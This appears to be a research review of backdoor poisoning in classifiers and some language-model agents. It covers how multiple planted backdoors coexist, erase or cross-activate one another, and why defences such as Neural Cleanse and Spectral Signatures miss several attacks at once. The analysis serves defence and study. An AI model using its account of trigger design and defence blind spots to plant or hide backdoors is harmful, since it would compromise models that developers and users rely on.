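Because a checkerboard almost never appears in the corner of an ordinary photograph, a model can learn that a checkerboard means "airplane" without changing its answers for ordinary images. Training favours this narrow rule because if the model started to label frogs without a checkerboard as airplanes, its loss on thousands of clean frog images would rise, and training would correct it. A second trigger adds another rule of the same kind. The two rules don't interfere with each other or with the classification of ordinary images, as long as the model can distinguish the triggers from each other and from ordinary image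 content.

The model's internal representations fit this account. Li and colleagues plotted how ResNet-18 represents images with each of the ten triggers. With a shared target or random targets, images clustered by trigger, even though the model could have grouped all the triggered images together when the target was shared. With next-class targets, there were no meaningful clusters. These plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they are suggestive at best.

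Each relabelled image still leaves the classifier with one fewer correct example. If 8% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, 46,000 clean images remain, which is plenty for ten classes. The same percentage may reduce accuracy more in a small or difficult dataset, as the 20-class ImageNet test suggests.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that the number of extra rules a simple two-label classifier can learn depends on what they call its memorization capacity. Informally, this is the number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which the classifier can assign any labels while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly.

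To state this exactly, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary inputs and $h^*$ the correct classifier, which belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs, $X_1$ to $X_k$, with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, each $+1$ or $-1$, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

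$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

For backdoors, each $X_i$ is the set of inputs that carry the $i$-th trigger. The first condition then means that every backdoor works, and the second means that clean accuracy stays perfect.

A small spam filter shows how this works. Suppose it describes each email with three numbers. The first, $x_1$, measures how much the wording resembles spam. It lies between 1 and 2 for spam and between −2 and −1 for legitimate mail. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the email contains a rare symbol and 0 if it doesn't, and $x_3$ does the same for another rare symbol. No ordinary email contains either symbol. The filter gives each number a weight and marks an email as spam if the weighted sum is positive. The correct rule is $x_1 > 0$.

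One attacker wants spam with the first symbol to get through. Another wants a competitor's legitimate mail, which they can mark with the second symbol, to end up in the spam folder. The following rule serves both:

$$x_1 - 4x_2 + 4x_3 > 0.$$

In an ordinary email, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero, so the rule reduces to the correct one and clean accuracy doesn't change. Spam with the first symbol scores at most $2 - 4 = -2$ and gets through. Legitimate mail with the second symbol scores at least $-2 + 4 = 2$ and goes to the spam folder. Changing the signs in front of the two 4s produces any other pair of targets, so the memorization capacity is at least 2.

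Manoj and Blum prove more generally that if inputs have $d$ dimensions but ordinary data occupy only $s$ of them, and there is a clear gap between the two classes, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least $d - s$. Here that bound is $3 - 1 = 2$. When there are many more dimensions than the data use, a random trigger will probably work too, so an attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are unused.

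They also prove that a capacity of at least $k$ lets an attacker carry out $k$ attacks at once. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success for attack $i$ is of the order of

$$m_i = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)\right).$$

$\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can accept failure, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee does not hold. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is and an upper limit on the memorization capacity. The number of attacks appears only inside the logarithm. If $\delta$ is 5%, the logarithm is 3.0 for one attack and 5.3 for ten, so each attacker needs only slightly more poison when nine others are active. The total amount of poison still grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks.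 The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that language models of different sizes needed about the same number of poisoned documents.

Some problems have a capacity of zero. If ordinary emails took every combination of values for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ within some range, right up to the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, any real change to the filter's rule would mislabel some of them. Manoj and Blum prove that no backdoor attack can meet their conditions when the capacity is zero. But these conditions are strict and require a classifier that makes no mistakes on either the clean or the poisoned training data. An attacker who accepts a small loss of clean accuracy may still succeed.

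Spare capacity can also come from the classifier itself. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, leaving no part of the range unused. If the correct label changes once along the line but the learner can choose classifiers with up to seven changes, six changes are spare. Mislabelling a single point takes two changes, one on each side, so the classifier can memorise three such points. Clean accuracy is unaffected because single points have zero probability.

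Real photographs probably vary at least a little in every direction, but they vary much less in some directions than in others. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows that the best trigger shifts an input in the direction in which clean data vary least. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily small trigger can work. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds the same best direction for a family of simple linear models. It also finds that, beyond a certain strength, a stronger trigger makes the attack less effective. Both analyses concern a single backdoor.

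None of this proves that a deep network can hold many backdoors. Manoj and Blum point out that their result does not automatically cover neural networks, because the VC dimension cannot explain why these networks do well on new data. The formula also greatly overestimates how many poisoned images an attack on such a network needs. Large image networks can fit random labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which suggests a VC dimension at least that large. By the formula, each attack would then need more poisoned images than the training set contains, yet 500 were enough in Li and colleagues' experiments, and ten were nearly enough for the dynamic trigger.

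The theory also gives no capacity figure for a network such as ResNet-50, so we cannot use it to predict how many backdoors one would hold. Neither team planted more than ten at once. With 500 images per trigger and a shared target, all ten had an ASR above 90% on all four networks, so the limit for image classifiers under these conditions is probably higher than ten.

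## When do backdoors strengthen, weaken or erase one another?

Backdoors mostly coexist when a model learns them at the same time. When a model learns them one after another, a new backdoor can erase an old one, especially if the two have different target labels. Sometimes an attack works only when other attacks are present. Researchers have described these effects, but their explanations are less developed.

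### An attack that works only in company

In tests by Alex and colleagues, the single-pixel attack on GTSRB had an ASR of 1.00% alone and 93.11% alongside five other attacks. It poisoned 4% of the training set both times, so the low ASR was not caused by too little poison.

Each figure comes from one run, but the researchers' tests of defences provide rough repeats. Three of the defences (Activation Clustering, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation) remove suspected images and retrain the network from scratch, and none of them stopped the single-pixel attack when the other attacks were present. Across the original run and the three retrained models, the single-pixel attack's ASR was 0.5% to 2.4% alone and 92.9% to 94.3% with the other attacks, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

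On CIFAR-10, the same attack seemed weaker alongside other attacks. But its results across the four models ranged from 50% to 67% alone and from 35% to 71% alongside others, so the drop may be due to chance.

Alex and colleagues compare the GTSRB result to an effect Schneider and colleagues found with their universal attack on ImageNet. That attack uses codes of 30 squares as triggers, and similar classes have similar codes. To design the codes, the attacker runs 25 images of each class through a publicly available classifier and finds the 30 directions in its internal representation that best separate the classes. Each square shows whether the class lies above the average in one of these directions.

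Suppose the codes for two breeds of terrier agree in 27 of the 30 squares. The network learns what those 27 squares mean from poison aimed at one breed, so it has only three left to learn from the other breed's poison.

To measure this effect, Schneider and colleagues gave 100 classes one poisoned image each and added increasing numbers of poisoned images to the other 900. The attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. It was almost as high when the extra poison targeted fewer classes. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the success rate was 72.77% when the rest of the poison targeted 900 classes and 67.72% when it targeted only 100.

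They also tried triggers without a code, giving each class its own random grid of coloured squares with the same size and position as before. This time, more poison in the 900 classes did not strengthen the backdoors in the other 100.

That comparison makes the GTSRB result hard to explain in the same way, because the attacks there have no common code and so are more like the random grids.

A likelier explanation involves only two of the attacks, the single pixel and the four-pixel checkerboard, which both sit in a corner of the image. With all the attacks present, their success rates on GTSRB differed by only 0.11 percentage points in the undefended model and by at most 1.1 points in the three retrained models. On CIFAR-10, the difference in the undefended model was 57 points.

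The two attacks may have been assigned the same target label on GTSRB. The network could then have learned the checkerboard, which is easier, and treated a single pixel as a faint version of it. The chance of such a match is only 1 in 43, but it would explain the result. If the labels differed, learning the checkerboard may still have made the network sensitive to fine detail in the corner, which could have helped it detect the single pixel. Alex and colleagues do not list the target labels, so their results fit both explanations. Training on these two attacks alone, once with the same target label and once with different ones, could show which is correct.

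Backdoors can also weaken one another. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021) reports that each attacker's success rate dropped as soon as several attackers with equal poisoning rates shared a dataset. The losses grew when the attackers chose the same target label or used more poison, and the paper calls the result of such an escalation "mutually assured destruction". It proposes that success rates fall because every extra attack changes the mix of features that the network associates with the target label. The finding on shared targets conflicts with the parallel tests by Li and colleagues, whose ten triggers worked best with a shared target. It is not clear why the results differ.

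### New backdoors can erase old ones

Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in stages of ten passes through the data, adding a new trigger at each stage. The single-pixel trigger's ASR started at 91.85%, then fell to 40.95% after the checkerboard stage and to 2.48% after the next stage, which introduced Trojan, a patch that the attacker optimises in advance. Most other triggers also faded as new ones arrived. But in the parallel tests, the single-pixel trigger had an ASR of at least 76% on the same network alongside nine other triggers, whatever the arrangement of target labels.

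According to the researchers' formulas, the poisoned images from earlier stages stay in the training set. If so, the network lost the single-pixel backdoor while still training on images poisoned with the single-pixel trigger. That is hard to believe, because it learned from such images without difficulty in the parallel tests. More probably, each stage contained only the newest attacker's poison, which would also be closer to the fine-tuning scenario the researchers have in mind.

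When training in a new backdoor weakens an earlier one, the cause may partly be catastrophic forgetting, in which a network usually gets worse at a task when training continues without it. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) argues that attackers who rely on poisoning must therefore plant all their backdoors together, and will lose them if someone else later trains a new one into the model. It proposes editing the weights directly instead, so that attackers can add backdoors at different times with little effect on the earlier ones.

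In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) separated forgetting from interference. They first planted a backdoor in a ResNet with a trigger that warps the image slightly and leads to class 1 of CIFAR-10. Then they trained in a second backdoor, with a pixel pattern that leads to class 0. The first backdoor's success rate fell steadily, and clearly more than when they fine-tuned the model on clean data instead. They call the additional drop a collision.

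This demonstration used only one pair of triggers, but the team's defence provides more evidence. The defence is for federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server merges the results. The server plants a harmless backdoor in the model before sending it out. If a copy comes back without this backdoor, the participant has probably planted another one. In tests on three image datasets, the method identified more than 95% of malicious participants and wrongly flagged fewer than 10.5% of honest ones. For this to work, the attacker's backdoor, which had a different target, must have regularly erased the server's.

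Two backdoors with the same target seem to coexist even when they are introduced one after the other. Li, Gu and colleagues take this claim from BackdoorIndicator, an earlier defence that depends on it. Their own demonstration covers only backdoors with different targets.

They attribute both effects to where the network represents triggers. Triggers look unlike anything in the clean data, so the network represents them in a region that ordinary images don't use. If the second backdoor has the same target label as the first, training strengthens the link between this region and that label. If it has a different target, training links the region to the new label and the first backdoor stops working.

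This explanation is incomplete, because backdoors with different targets mostly coexist in parallel training, and the network could not give their triggers different labels without distinguishing them within the region. The outcome probably depends on whether the training data still include examples of both backdoors. In parallel training they do, so any change that damages one backdoor raises the loss. Once the old examples are gone, nothing in the training data counteracts the damage.

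### Triggers that activate another backdoor

In cross-activation, one trigger sets off a backdoor that an attacker planted with a different trigger. Li and colleagues report this for several pairs in their sequential experiment and highlight the following figures.

| Other trigger | Checkerboard backdoor | Dynamic backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 100% | 93.66% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | – |
| Adv (altered checkerboard) | 56% | 55.20% |
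| Smooth pattern | 45% | 35.74% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% (its own trigger) |
| Photo filter | 38.51% | 76.69% |

They suggest that triggers with similar pixel patterns activate each other's backdoors. For example, the Trojan and Dynamic triggers both come from optimisation, and each activates the other's backdoor. The Dynamic trigger activates the Trojan backdoor 79.18% of the time.

But each column of the table may instead show how well a single trigger worked after successive stages of training. Li and colleagues also write that the checkerboard's success rate recovered from 45% to 100% because of the Dynamic attack, and these are the figures in the checkerboard column for the smooth pattern and the Dynamic trigger. If so, the column describes a backdoor that faded and came back, and it is not evidence that other triggers could activate it.

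The Dynamic column would still be good evidence of cross-activation. If the stages ran in the order of the table, the Dynamic trigger worked 93.66% of the time right after the Trojan stage, before the network had trained on any Dynamic images.

Even if the researchers' interpretation is correct, cross-activation is hard to detect in a model with several backdoors. If the backdoors share a target, an image with the Trojan trigger may get the target label through the Trojan backdoor alone.

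The researchers avoided this problem in their hybrid attack, where they trained a model on blends of four triggers and tested the triggers separately. The photo filter reached an ASR of 96.70% early in training and settled at 52.86%. The warping trigger reached 45.81% and settled at 21.37%. Two triggers from outside the blend, a faint pattern and faint stripes, also worked for a while in the middle of training but not at the end.

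### Patterns that no attacker planted

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for new patterns that activate an existing backdoor. They began with a classifier that had one backdoor and recorded its internal representations of a set of images, with and without the trigger. From the averages, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, they calculated what they call the backdoor direction:

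$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

The numerator is the average shift that the trigger causes, and dividing it by its length leaves only the direction. The researchers then shifted the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images in this direction without adding a trigger. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the trigger's shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

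Next, they searched for a small change to each image that would produce the target label and shift the representation in the backdoor direction. No pixel could change by more than about an eighth of its full range. The search succeeded for 63% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset, the network and the original trigger. In one network, the original warping trigger worked on 60.29% of CIFAR-10 images, while the new patterns worked on all of them.

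New patterns often worked even after a defence had neutralised the original trigger. One such defence, Neural Attention Distillation, fine-tunes the poisoned model using a cleaned-up copy as a guide. It cut the success rate of the original triggers to between 7% and 10%, about chance level, but the search for new patterns still succeeded for 63% to 85% of images.

These results don't prove that the patterns use the backdoor. Small, optimised changes can fool most image classifiers, even unpoisoned ones, and the main results do not include the same search on a clean model. On CIFAR-10, a standard search that did not use the backdoor direction did about as well, with success rates between 93.63% and 100% on ResNet-18. Each new pattern is also specific to one image, whereas an attacker can add an ordinary trigger to any image. The shift experiment is inconclusive too, because moving a frog's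 representation towards that of a real airplane would presumably also change the label.

Still, cross-activation and these new patterns suggest that the number of triggers doesn't reliably indicate the number of backdoors. Ten triggers may work through the same internal direction, and a single backdoor may respond to patterns that no attacker chose. A defence that disables one known trigger may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

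### Three possible causes

Li and colleagues propose three mechanisms for these interactions: dominant features, shared features and residual traces in the weights. They present these as preliminary ideas and did not test them.

The paper's own parallel tests count against its first idea, that conspicuous triggers such as the checkerboard dominate training and crowd out subtle ones such as the photo filter and the warping. With random targets and 500 images per trigger, the filter and the warping both had a mean attack success rate above 96%, while the checkerboard worked only about half the time.

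Dominance has more support when one image carries two triggers. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023) used it in *Bab* to filter training data. They planted a deliberately weak backdoor with its own label in ten small models, then added its trigger to every training image. If any model gave an image a label other than the backdoor's, they discarded the image, assuming that a stronger trigger had overridden theirs. On CIFAR-10, at most 0.28% of the attacker's images escaped, so the attacker's triggers nearly always overrode theirs in at least one model. This shows which backdoor decides an image's label, but not which one survives further training.

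Shared features could explain more of the evidence. If two triggers activate the same parts of a network, training on one will change the response to the other, which could cause collisions, cross-activation and perhaps the single pixel's success on GTSRB. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), researchers added two triggers to a language model that already had a backdoor. The model's last layer represented the new triggers close to the old one, although they led to a different output. In Li and colleagues' image classifiers, however, the triggers mostly formed separate clusters. Both findings rest on the same kind of simplified plot.

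The collision experiment comes closest to a test of shared features, because it shows that forgetting during clean training cannot explain the whole loss. To show that overlapping features cause the rest, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the same two triggers and a shared target, and measure how much the representations overlap.

A backdoor might come back because part of it remains in the weights after it stops working, and later training on a similar trigger revives it. The checkerboard's recovery from 45% to 100% fits this idea. But the Dynamic trigger may resemble the checkerboard so closely that a network trained only on the Dynamic trigger would also respond to the checkerboard. Li and colleagues could have checked this by training a clean network on the Dynamic trigger alone and testing it with the checkerboard, but they do not report such a test.

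### Models trained in stages

Developers often train a model on one large dataset and then fine-tune it on others, so attackers may poison different stages. Attackers who poison the same stage can mostly ignore each other, judging by the parallel tests. But an attacker who poisons a later stage may erase a backdoor planted earlier, particularly if the two attackers have different targets. This can happen even if neither knows about the other.

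Developers cannot rely on new backdoors to erase old ones and clean their models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that learned two to four backdoors together and were then fine-tuned to add an unrelated one. Some of the original backdoors disappeared, but others survived. Even when a new backdoor erases an old one, the model still has the new one.

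The choice of data for later stages probably matters too. Developers sometimes mix earlier training data into fine-tuning so that the model does not forget what it has learned. If that data contains poison, fine-tuning will train the model on the old backdoor again, and the conditions will be closer to parallel training, in which backdoors with different targets usually survive.

A developer who tests a model only between two stages can also underestimate a backdoor. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the checkerboard trigger worked on less than half of the images after one stage and on all of them after the next, apparently without any new checkerboard poison.

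## Why do defences built for one attack fail against several?

Most backdoor defences look for a single sign of an attack, such as a class that the model predicts too readily or a group of images that it represents differently from the rest. When several attacks are present, that sign may no longer stand out, or the defence may find one attack and miss the others. But many failures in multi-attack tests happen simply because the defence could not handle that type of attack even on its own.

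Alex and colleagues tested eight defences and suggest why each should fail against several attacks at once. They report an experimental check of only the Neural Cleanse explanation, so the others are largely conjecture. Their single-attack results help test these explanations, because if a defence already fails against one attack alone, the other attacks are not needed to explain the failure.

### Neural Cleanse

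Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start with a finished model and some clean images. For each class, they search for the smallest change that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a class $t$, the search minimises

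$$L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered image to class $t$. The second is a weight $\lambda$ times the mask size, which is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels. The researchers adjust $\lambda$ so that the model assigns more than 99% of the altered images to class $t$. If a class has a backdoor with a four-pixel trigger, a mask size of about 4 should be enough. For a clean class, the mask has to cover much more of the image.

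The defence then looks for a class with an unusually small mask. If $s_i$ is the mask size for class $i$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median over all classes, the score is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \tilde{s}|}.$$

The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the sizes typically vary. The constant 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes are normally distributed. The defence flags a class if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

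Here are two invented examples with ten classes:

| | One attacked class | Six attacked classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked mask sizes | 10 | 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25 |
| Clean mask sizes | 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 | 97, 99, 101, 103 |
| Median | 99.5 | 22.5 |
| MAD | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Score of the smallest mask | 89.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 24 | 12.5 / (1.4826 × 11.5) ≈ 0.7 |

The smallest mask has the same size in both cases, but with six attacked classes it is close to the median, so the defence does not flag it. The four clean classes now have scores above 4, but the defence does not flag them either because their masks are larger than the median.

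Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes are free of backdoors. They argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to plant many. This argument is less convincing for independent attackers, since each may plant only one backdoor without knowing how many others there are. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) point out in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that any defence of this kind needs enough untargeted classes to establish what is normal, so they judge each class separately instead.

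Wang and colleagues also tested how many attacked classes their method could detect. The limit was 3 out of 10 on handwritten digits, 8 out of 43 on GTSRB, and 24 out of 65 and 375 out of 1,283 on two sets of faces. These limits are all well below half, probably because real mask sizes are less clearly separated than in the example. One of their models with a single backdoor scored 3.9, compared with 24 in the example.

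The search for masks still worked beyond these limits, where the comparison between classes failed. When every GTSRB class had a backdoor, the researchers recovered a trigger for each one and retrained the model to ignore them all, which reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

When several triggers share a target label, a single run of a defence can miss most of them. Wang and colleagues used nine triggers, white squares in different positions, that all targeted one GTSRB class. One run of the defence found and repaired only one of the nine backdoors. After three runs, each trigger had an attack success rate below 5%.

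### Does the median explain the failures?

In tests by Alex and colleagues, Neural Cleanse made no difference on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB when all attacks were present. Every figure was identical to the undefended model's, so the defence evidently flagged nothing. Alex and colleagues attribute this to the median. They say they verified the explanation, but do not give mask sizes or say which dataset they checked.

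The explanation suits CIFAR-10. With seven random targets among ten classes, the expected number of attacked classes is

$$10 \times (1 - 0.9^7) \approx 5.2.$$

At least four classes have a backdoor in about 98% of random draws, which exceeds the limit of three that Wang and colleagues found for ten digits. The Imagenette result also fits this explanation. Five attacks there target about 4.1 of the ten classes on average, so the median mask size would often still be that of a clean class, and Neural Cleanse did flag something and removed one of the five backdoors.

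The published explanation does not obviously cover six attacks on GTSRB. They can hit at most 6 of the dataset's 43 classes, so the median should still belong to a clean class. Six is also below the limit of eight that Wang and colleagues measured on the same dataset. If clean mask sizes follow a normal curve, a class that would score 3 as the only attacked class would still score about 2.4 if five others were attacked too. Neural Cleanse had also removed four of the six GTSRB backdoors when each was the only one present.

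Perhaps a model with several backdoors has more varied mask sizes for its clean classes, which would increase the MAD and lower every score. Checking the mask sizes would show whether this happened.

Other failures do not depend on the number of attacks. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse had no effect on the random-noise backdoor even when it was the only attack. The noise covers all 1,024 pixels at a strength of 7.5%, which corresponds to a mask size of about 77. The defence did remove the dimple-pattern backdoor, which has a strength of 2.5% and a mask size of about 26. The noise may need too large a mask to stand out.

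The single-pixel attack also escaped detection on CIFAR-10 when used alone. Its trigger worked on only 67% of images, while the search looks for a change that works on more than 99%, so the search may have settled on a larger mask. Wang, Mei and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches of this kind also miss triggers that are not pixel patterns, such as a change in the image's style.

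The choice of target labels also matters. Li and colleagues applied four detection methods, including Neural Cleanse, to models with ten triggers. The methods worked well when all the triggers had the same target, but much worse when the targets were random or the next class in the list. The number of triggers was the same in each case, so it cannot fully explain the difference. With random or next-class targets, mask sizes varied across the classes without any clear pattern.

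The next-class result may not depend on having several attacks either. Even a single next-class trigger targets all the classes, so no single mask based on it would send every image to the same class. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of original and target class. In their test, this search found a backdoor that affects only one such pair.

### Two groups in every class

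Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned images within each class. Both treat a poisoned class as a mixture of two groups, one clean and one poisoned.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues train a model on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image. For each label, they reduce these activations to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even for a label with no poisoned images, so they need a further test to decide whether one of them is poison.

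One such test is the silhouette score, which is high when the two clusters are compact and far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the defender removes the smaller cluster and retrains. Alex and colleagues use this version and expect it to fail when several attacks poison one class, because the images then form more than two groups.

The original tests partly contradict this. Chen and colleagues poisoned a class of warning signs with altered stop signs and speed-limit signs. The algorithm put all the poisoned images in one cluster and all the clean ones in the other. It was almost as accurate when they poisoned a class of handwritten digits with images from three other classes. However, these tests varied the original class of the poisoned images but apparently used the same kind of trigger each time, so they don't show what happens with very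 different triggers.

The silhouette score did much worse. For the warning signs, it was 0.09 with or without the poison, so a defender who relied on it would have kept every poisoned image despite the perfect split. Chen and colleagues got better results by training a new model without the suspicious cluster and checking how it labelled the removed images. If the new model gave most of them a different label, they treated the cluster as poison.

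Several groups in one class cannot explain most of the failures that Alex and colleagues found. When each attack was tested alone, Activation Clustering stopped only the frequency attack on CIFAR-10 and only the checkerboard on GTSRB, and it stopped neither when the other attacks were present. The presence of other attacks can therefore explain at most one failure on each dataset. On GTSRB, six randomly chosen targets are all different about 69% of the time, in which case no class contains more than one attack. The explanation would still work if the checkerboard and the single pixel shared a target, which they may have.

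Spectral Signatures uses a different measure. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also begin with the model's internal representations of all the images in a class. They find the direction $v$ in which these vary most and score each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Here $r_i$ is the representation of image $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the class average. The defender assumes a number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many images, starting with the highest scores, and retrains.

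Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. They tested one backdoor at a time. The method has stayed much the same, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still describes it with one dominant direction per class.

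Now suppose two attacks have the same target and each contributes 5% of the images in the class. Let $\sigma$ be 1. Attack A shifts its images by 15 in one direction, and attack B shifts its images by 11 in a perpendicular direction. Either attack alone would meet the condition, because $15^2 = 225$ and $11^2 = 121$ both exceed $6/0.05 = 120$.

Together, the images in the class vary most in nearly the same direction as A's shift. If the groups follow normal curves, the average score is about 204 for A's images, 3.6 for B's and 1.5 for the clean images. Removing 15% of the class eliminates all of A's images but leaves about two thirds of B's. A second round should find B, since A would no longer determine the direction of greatest variation.

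A defence may also remove too few images. On CIFAR-10, an attack at a 1% poisoning rate adds about 500 images to a class of 5,000. Removing 15% of the class then takes out about 825 images, which is enough for one attack. If two such attacks target the same class, it contains about 1,000 poisoned images, but removing 15% takes out only about 900, so even a defence that ranked every poisoned image above every clean one would miss about 100.

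The problem is worse on GTSRB, where an average class has only 2.3% of the images. A single attack at 1% of the training set would make up about 30% of such a class, and the defence would remove at most half of it. This assumes that Alex and colleagues apply the 15% removal to each class, as Tran and colleagues do. The results from Alex and colleagues only partly fit this calculation. When each attack was used alone on GTSRB, the defence failed to stop the noise, dimple and frequency attacks at 1%, but it stopped the checkerboard attack at 2%.

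The dimple pattern on CIFAR-10 is a clearer case where other attacks seem to matter. Spectral Signatures removed this backdoor when it was the only attack, but left it almost fully effective when the others were present. A shared target could explain this in either of the two ways above.

### When one attack uses up the quota

Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that models learn a backdoor faster than they learn to recognise ordinary objects. After about 20 passes through the data, the original method picks the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. It then trains the model to get those images wrong so that the model unlearns the backdoor.

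On CIFAR-10, the 1% of images that the defence sets aside for their low loss amounts to 500, as many as one typical attack poisons in these tests. If the model learns two backdoors unusually fast, but one slightly faster than the other, the defence sets aside the 500 images of the faster attack and leaves the other 500 in the training data, although their loss is also suspiciously low. It would have caught either attack alone. Alex and colleagues give this as a reason to expect failure, but they did not test it.

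It also cannot be the whole reason for their own results, because they changed the method. They found the unlearning step unstable, so they removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, that is 7,500 images, while all seven attacks together poisoned only about 4,000. If the defence misses every image from a 500-image attack, the other attacks can account for at most 3,500 of the removed images. The remaining 4,000 or more must be clean images that had lower loss than the missed ones.

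A defence that removes a fixed number of images can also make fewer mistakes when more of the data is poisoned. If it is to remove all the poison, it can wrongly remove only about 3,500 clean images when all seven attacks are present, compared with 7,000 when a single attack poisons 1% of the data.

The assumption about speed also fails for some single attacks. Alex and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the single-pixel images had a higher loss than clean images throughout training, while the Narcissus images had a higher loss for the first ten passes and a lower one afterwards. A defence that looks only for low loss at one moment will therefore miss some attacks, however many are present. Anti-Backdoor Learning failed to stop any of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks when each was used alone, yet it greatly weakened two of them, Narcissus and frequency, when all seven were present.

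Cognitive Distillation also removes a fixed 15% of the images in these tests, but it ranks them by mask size. For each image, it searches for a mask that keeps only the smallest part needed to produce the same output from the model. If the image has a trigger, the trigger alone should be enough, so the defence removes the images with the smallest masks.

Alex and colleagues suggest that a model with many backdoors has to check that no other trigger is present before it responds to one. The model would then need more of the image, and poisoned images would look more like clean ones. Researchers could test this conjecture by comparing mask sizes for the same poisoned images in models with one backdoor and with several. It would not explain why the four-pixel checkerboard survived the defence on CIFAR-10 when it was the only attack, even though such a small trigger should need only a small mask.

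### Three defences that already struggled with one attack

Frequency Analysis uses a separate classifier to inspect each training image. The defender takes some clean images, adds artificial patterns to copies of them, and trains the classifier to tell the copies from the originals by their frequency spectra. The defender then removes the training images that the classifier labels as altered. This works only if the artificial patterns resemble the real triggers.

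The classifier classifies each image separately, without using the poisoned model, so other attacks should not affect its decisions. On CIFAR-10, however, the average clean accuracy after this defence was 33% in the single-attack tests and 91% with all the attacks. The classifier must have behaved very differently in the two settings for some other reason, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of the number of attacks.

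Causal Backdoor Defense first trains a weak model for only a few passes, so that it will ideally learn mainly the backdoors. It then trains a second model to rely on features that the weak one does not use. Alex and colleagues expect the weak model to miss backdoors that take longer to learn than others. If it trains for longer to catch them, it may also learn ordinary features, which the second model will then avoid. But the second model can lose ordinary features under a single attack too. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was about 70% with single attacks and 71% with all seven.

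Poisoned Sample Sensitivity compares a model's internal representation of an image before and after strong changes to the image, such as rotation. It assumes that these changes affect poisoned images more than clean ones. Alex and colleagues expect the changes to strongly affect both kinds of image in a model with several backdoors, which would hide the difference. They observed that the measure depends heavily on the details of training. This dependence may matter more than the number of attacks, because on CIFAR-10 the average ASR of single attacks was slightly higher with the defence than with none.

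### Why fine-tuning and pruning remove some backdoors and not others

A defender who has only the finished model can fine-tune it on clean images or remove some of its neurons. In both cases, the result depends on how the backdoor and the ordinary task share the network.

Fine-tuning changes the weights that affect the model's answers on clean images. This may break a backdoor that relies on some of the same weights, but it is likely to have little effect on one that relies mainly on weights that hardly affect those answers.

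Fine-pruning, as Chen and colleagues describe it, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images until accuracy drops to a set level, then fine-tunes what is left. This should remove a backdoor that uses inactive neurons, but one that shares active neurons with the ordinary task can survive.

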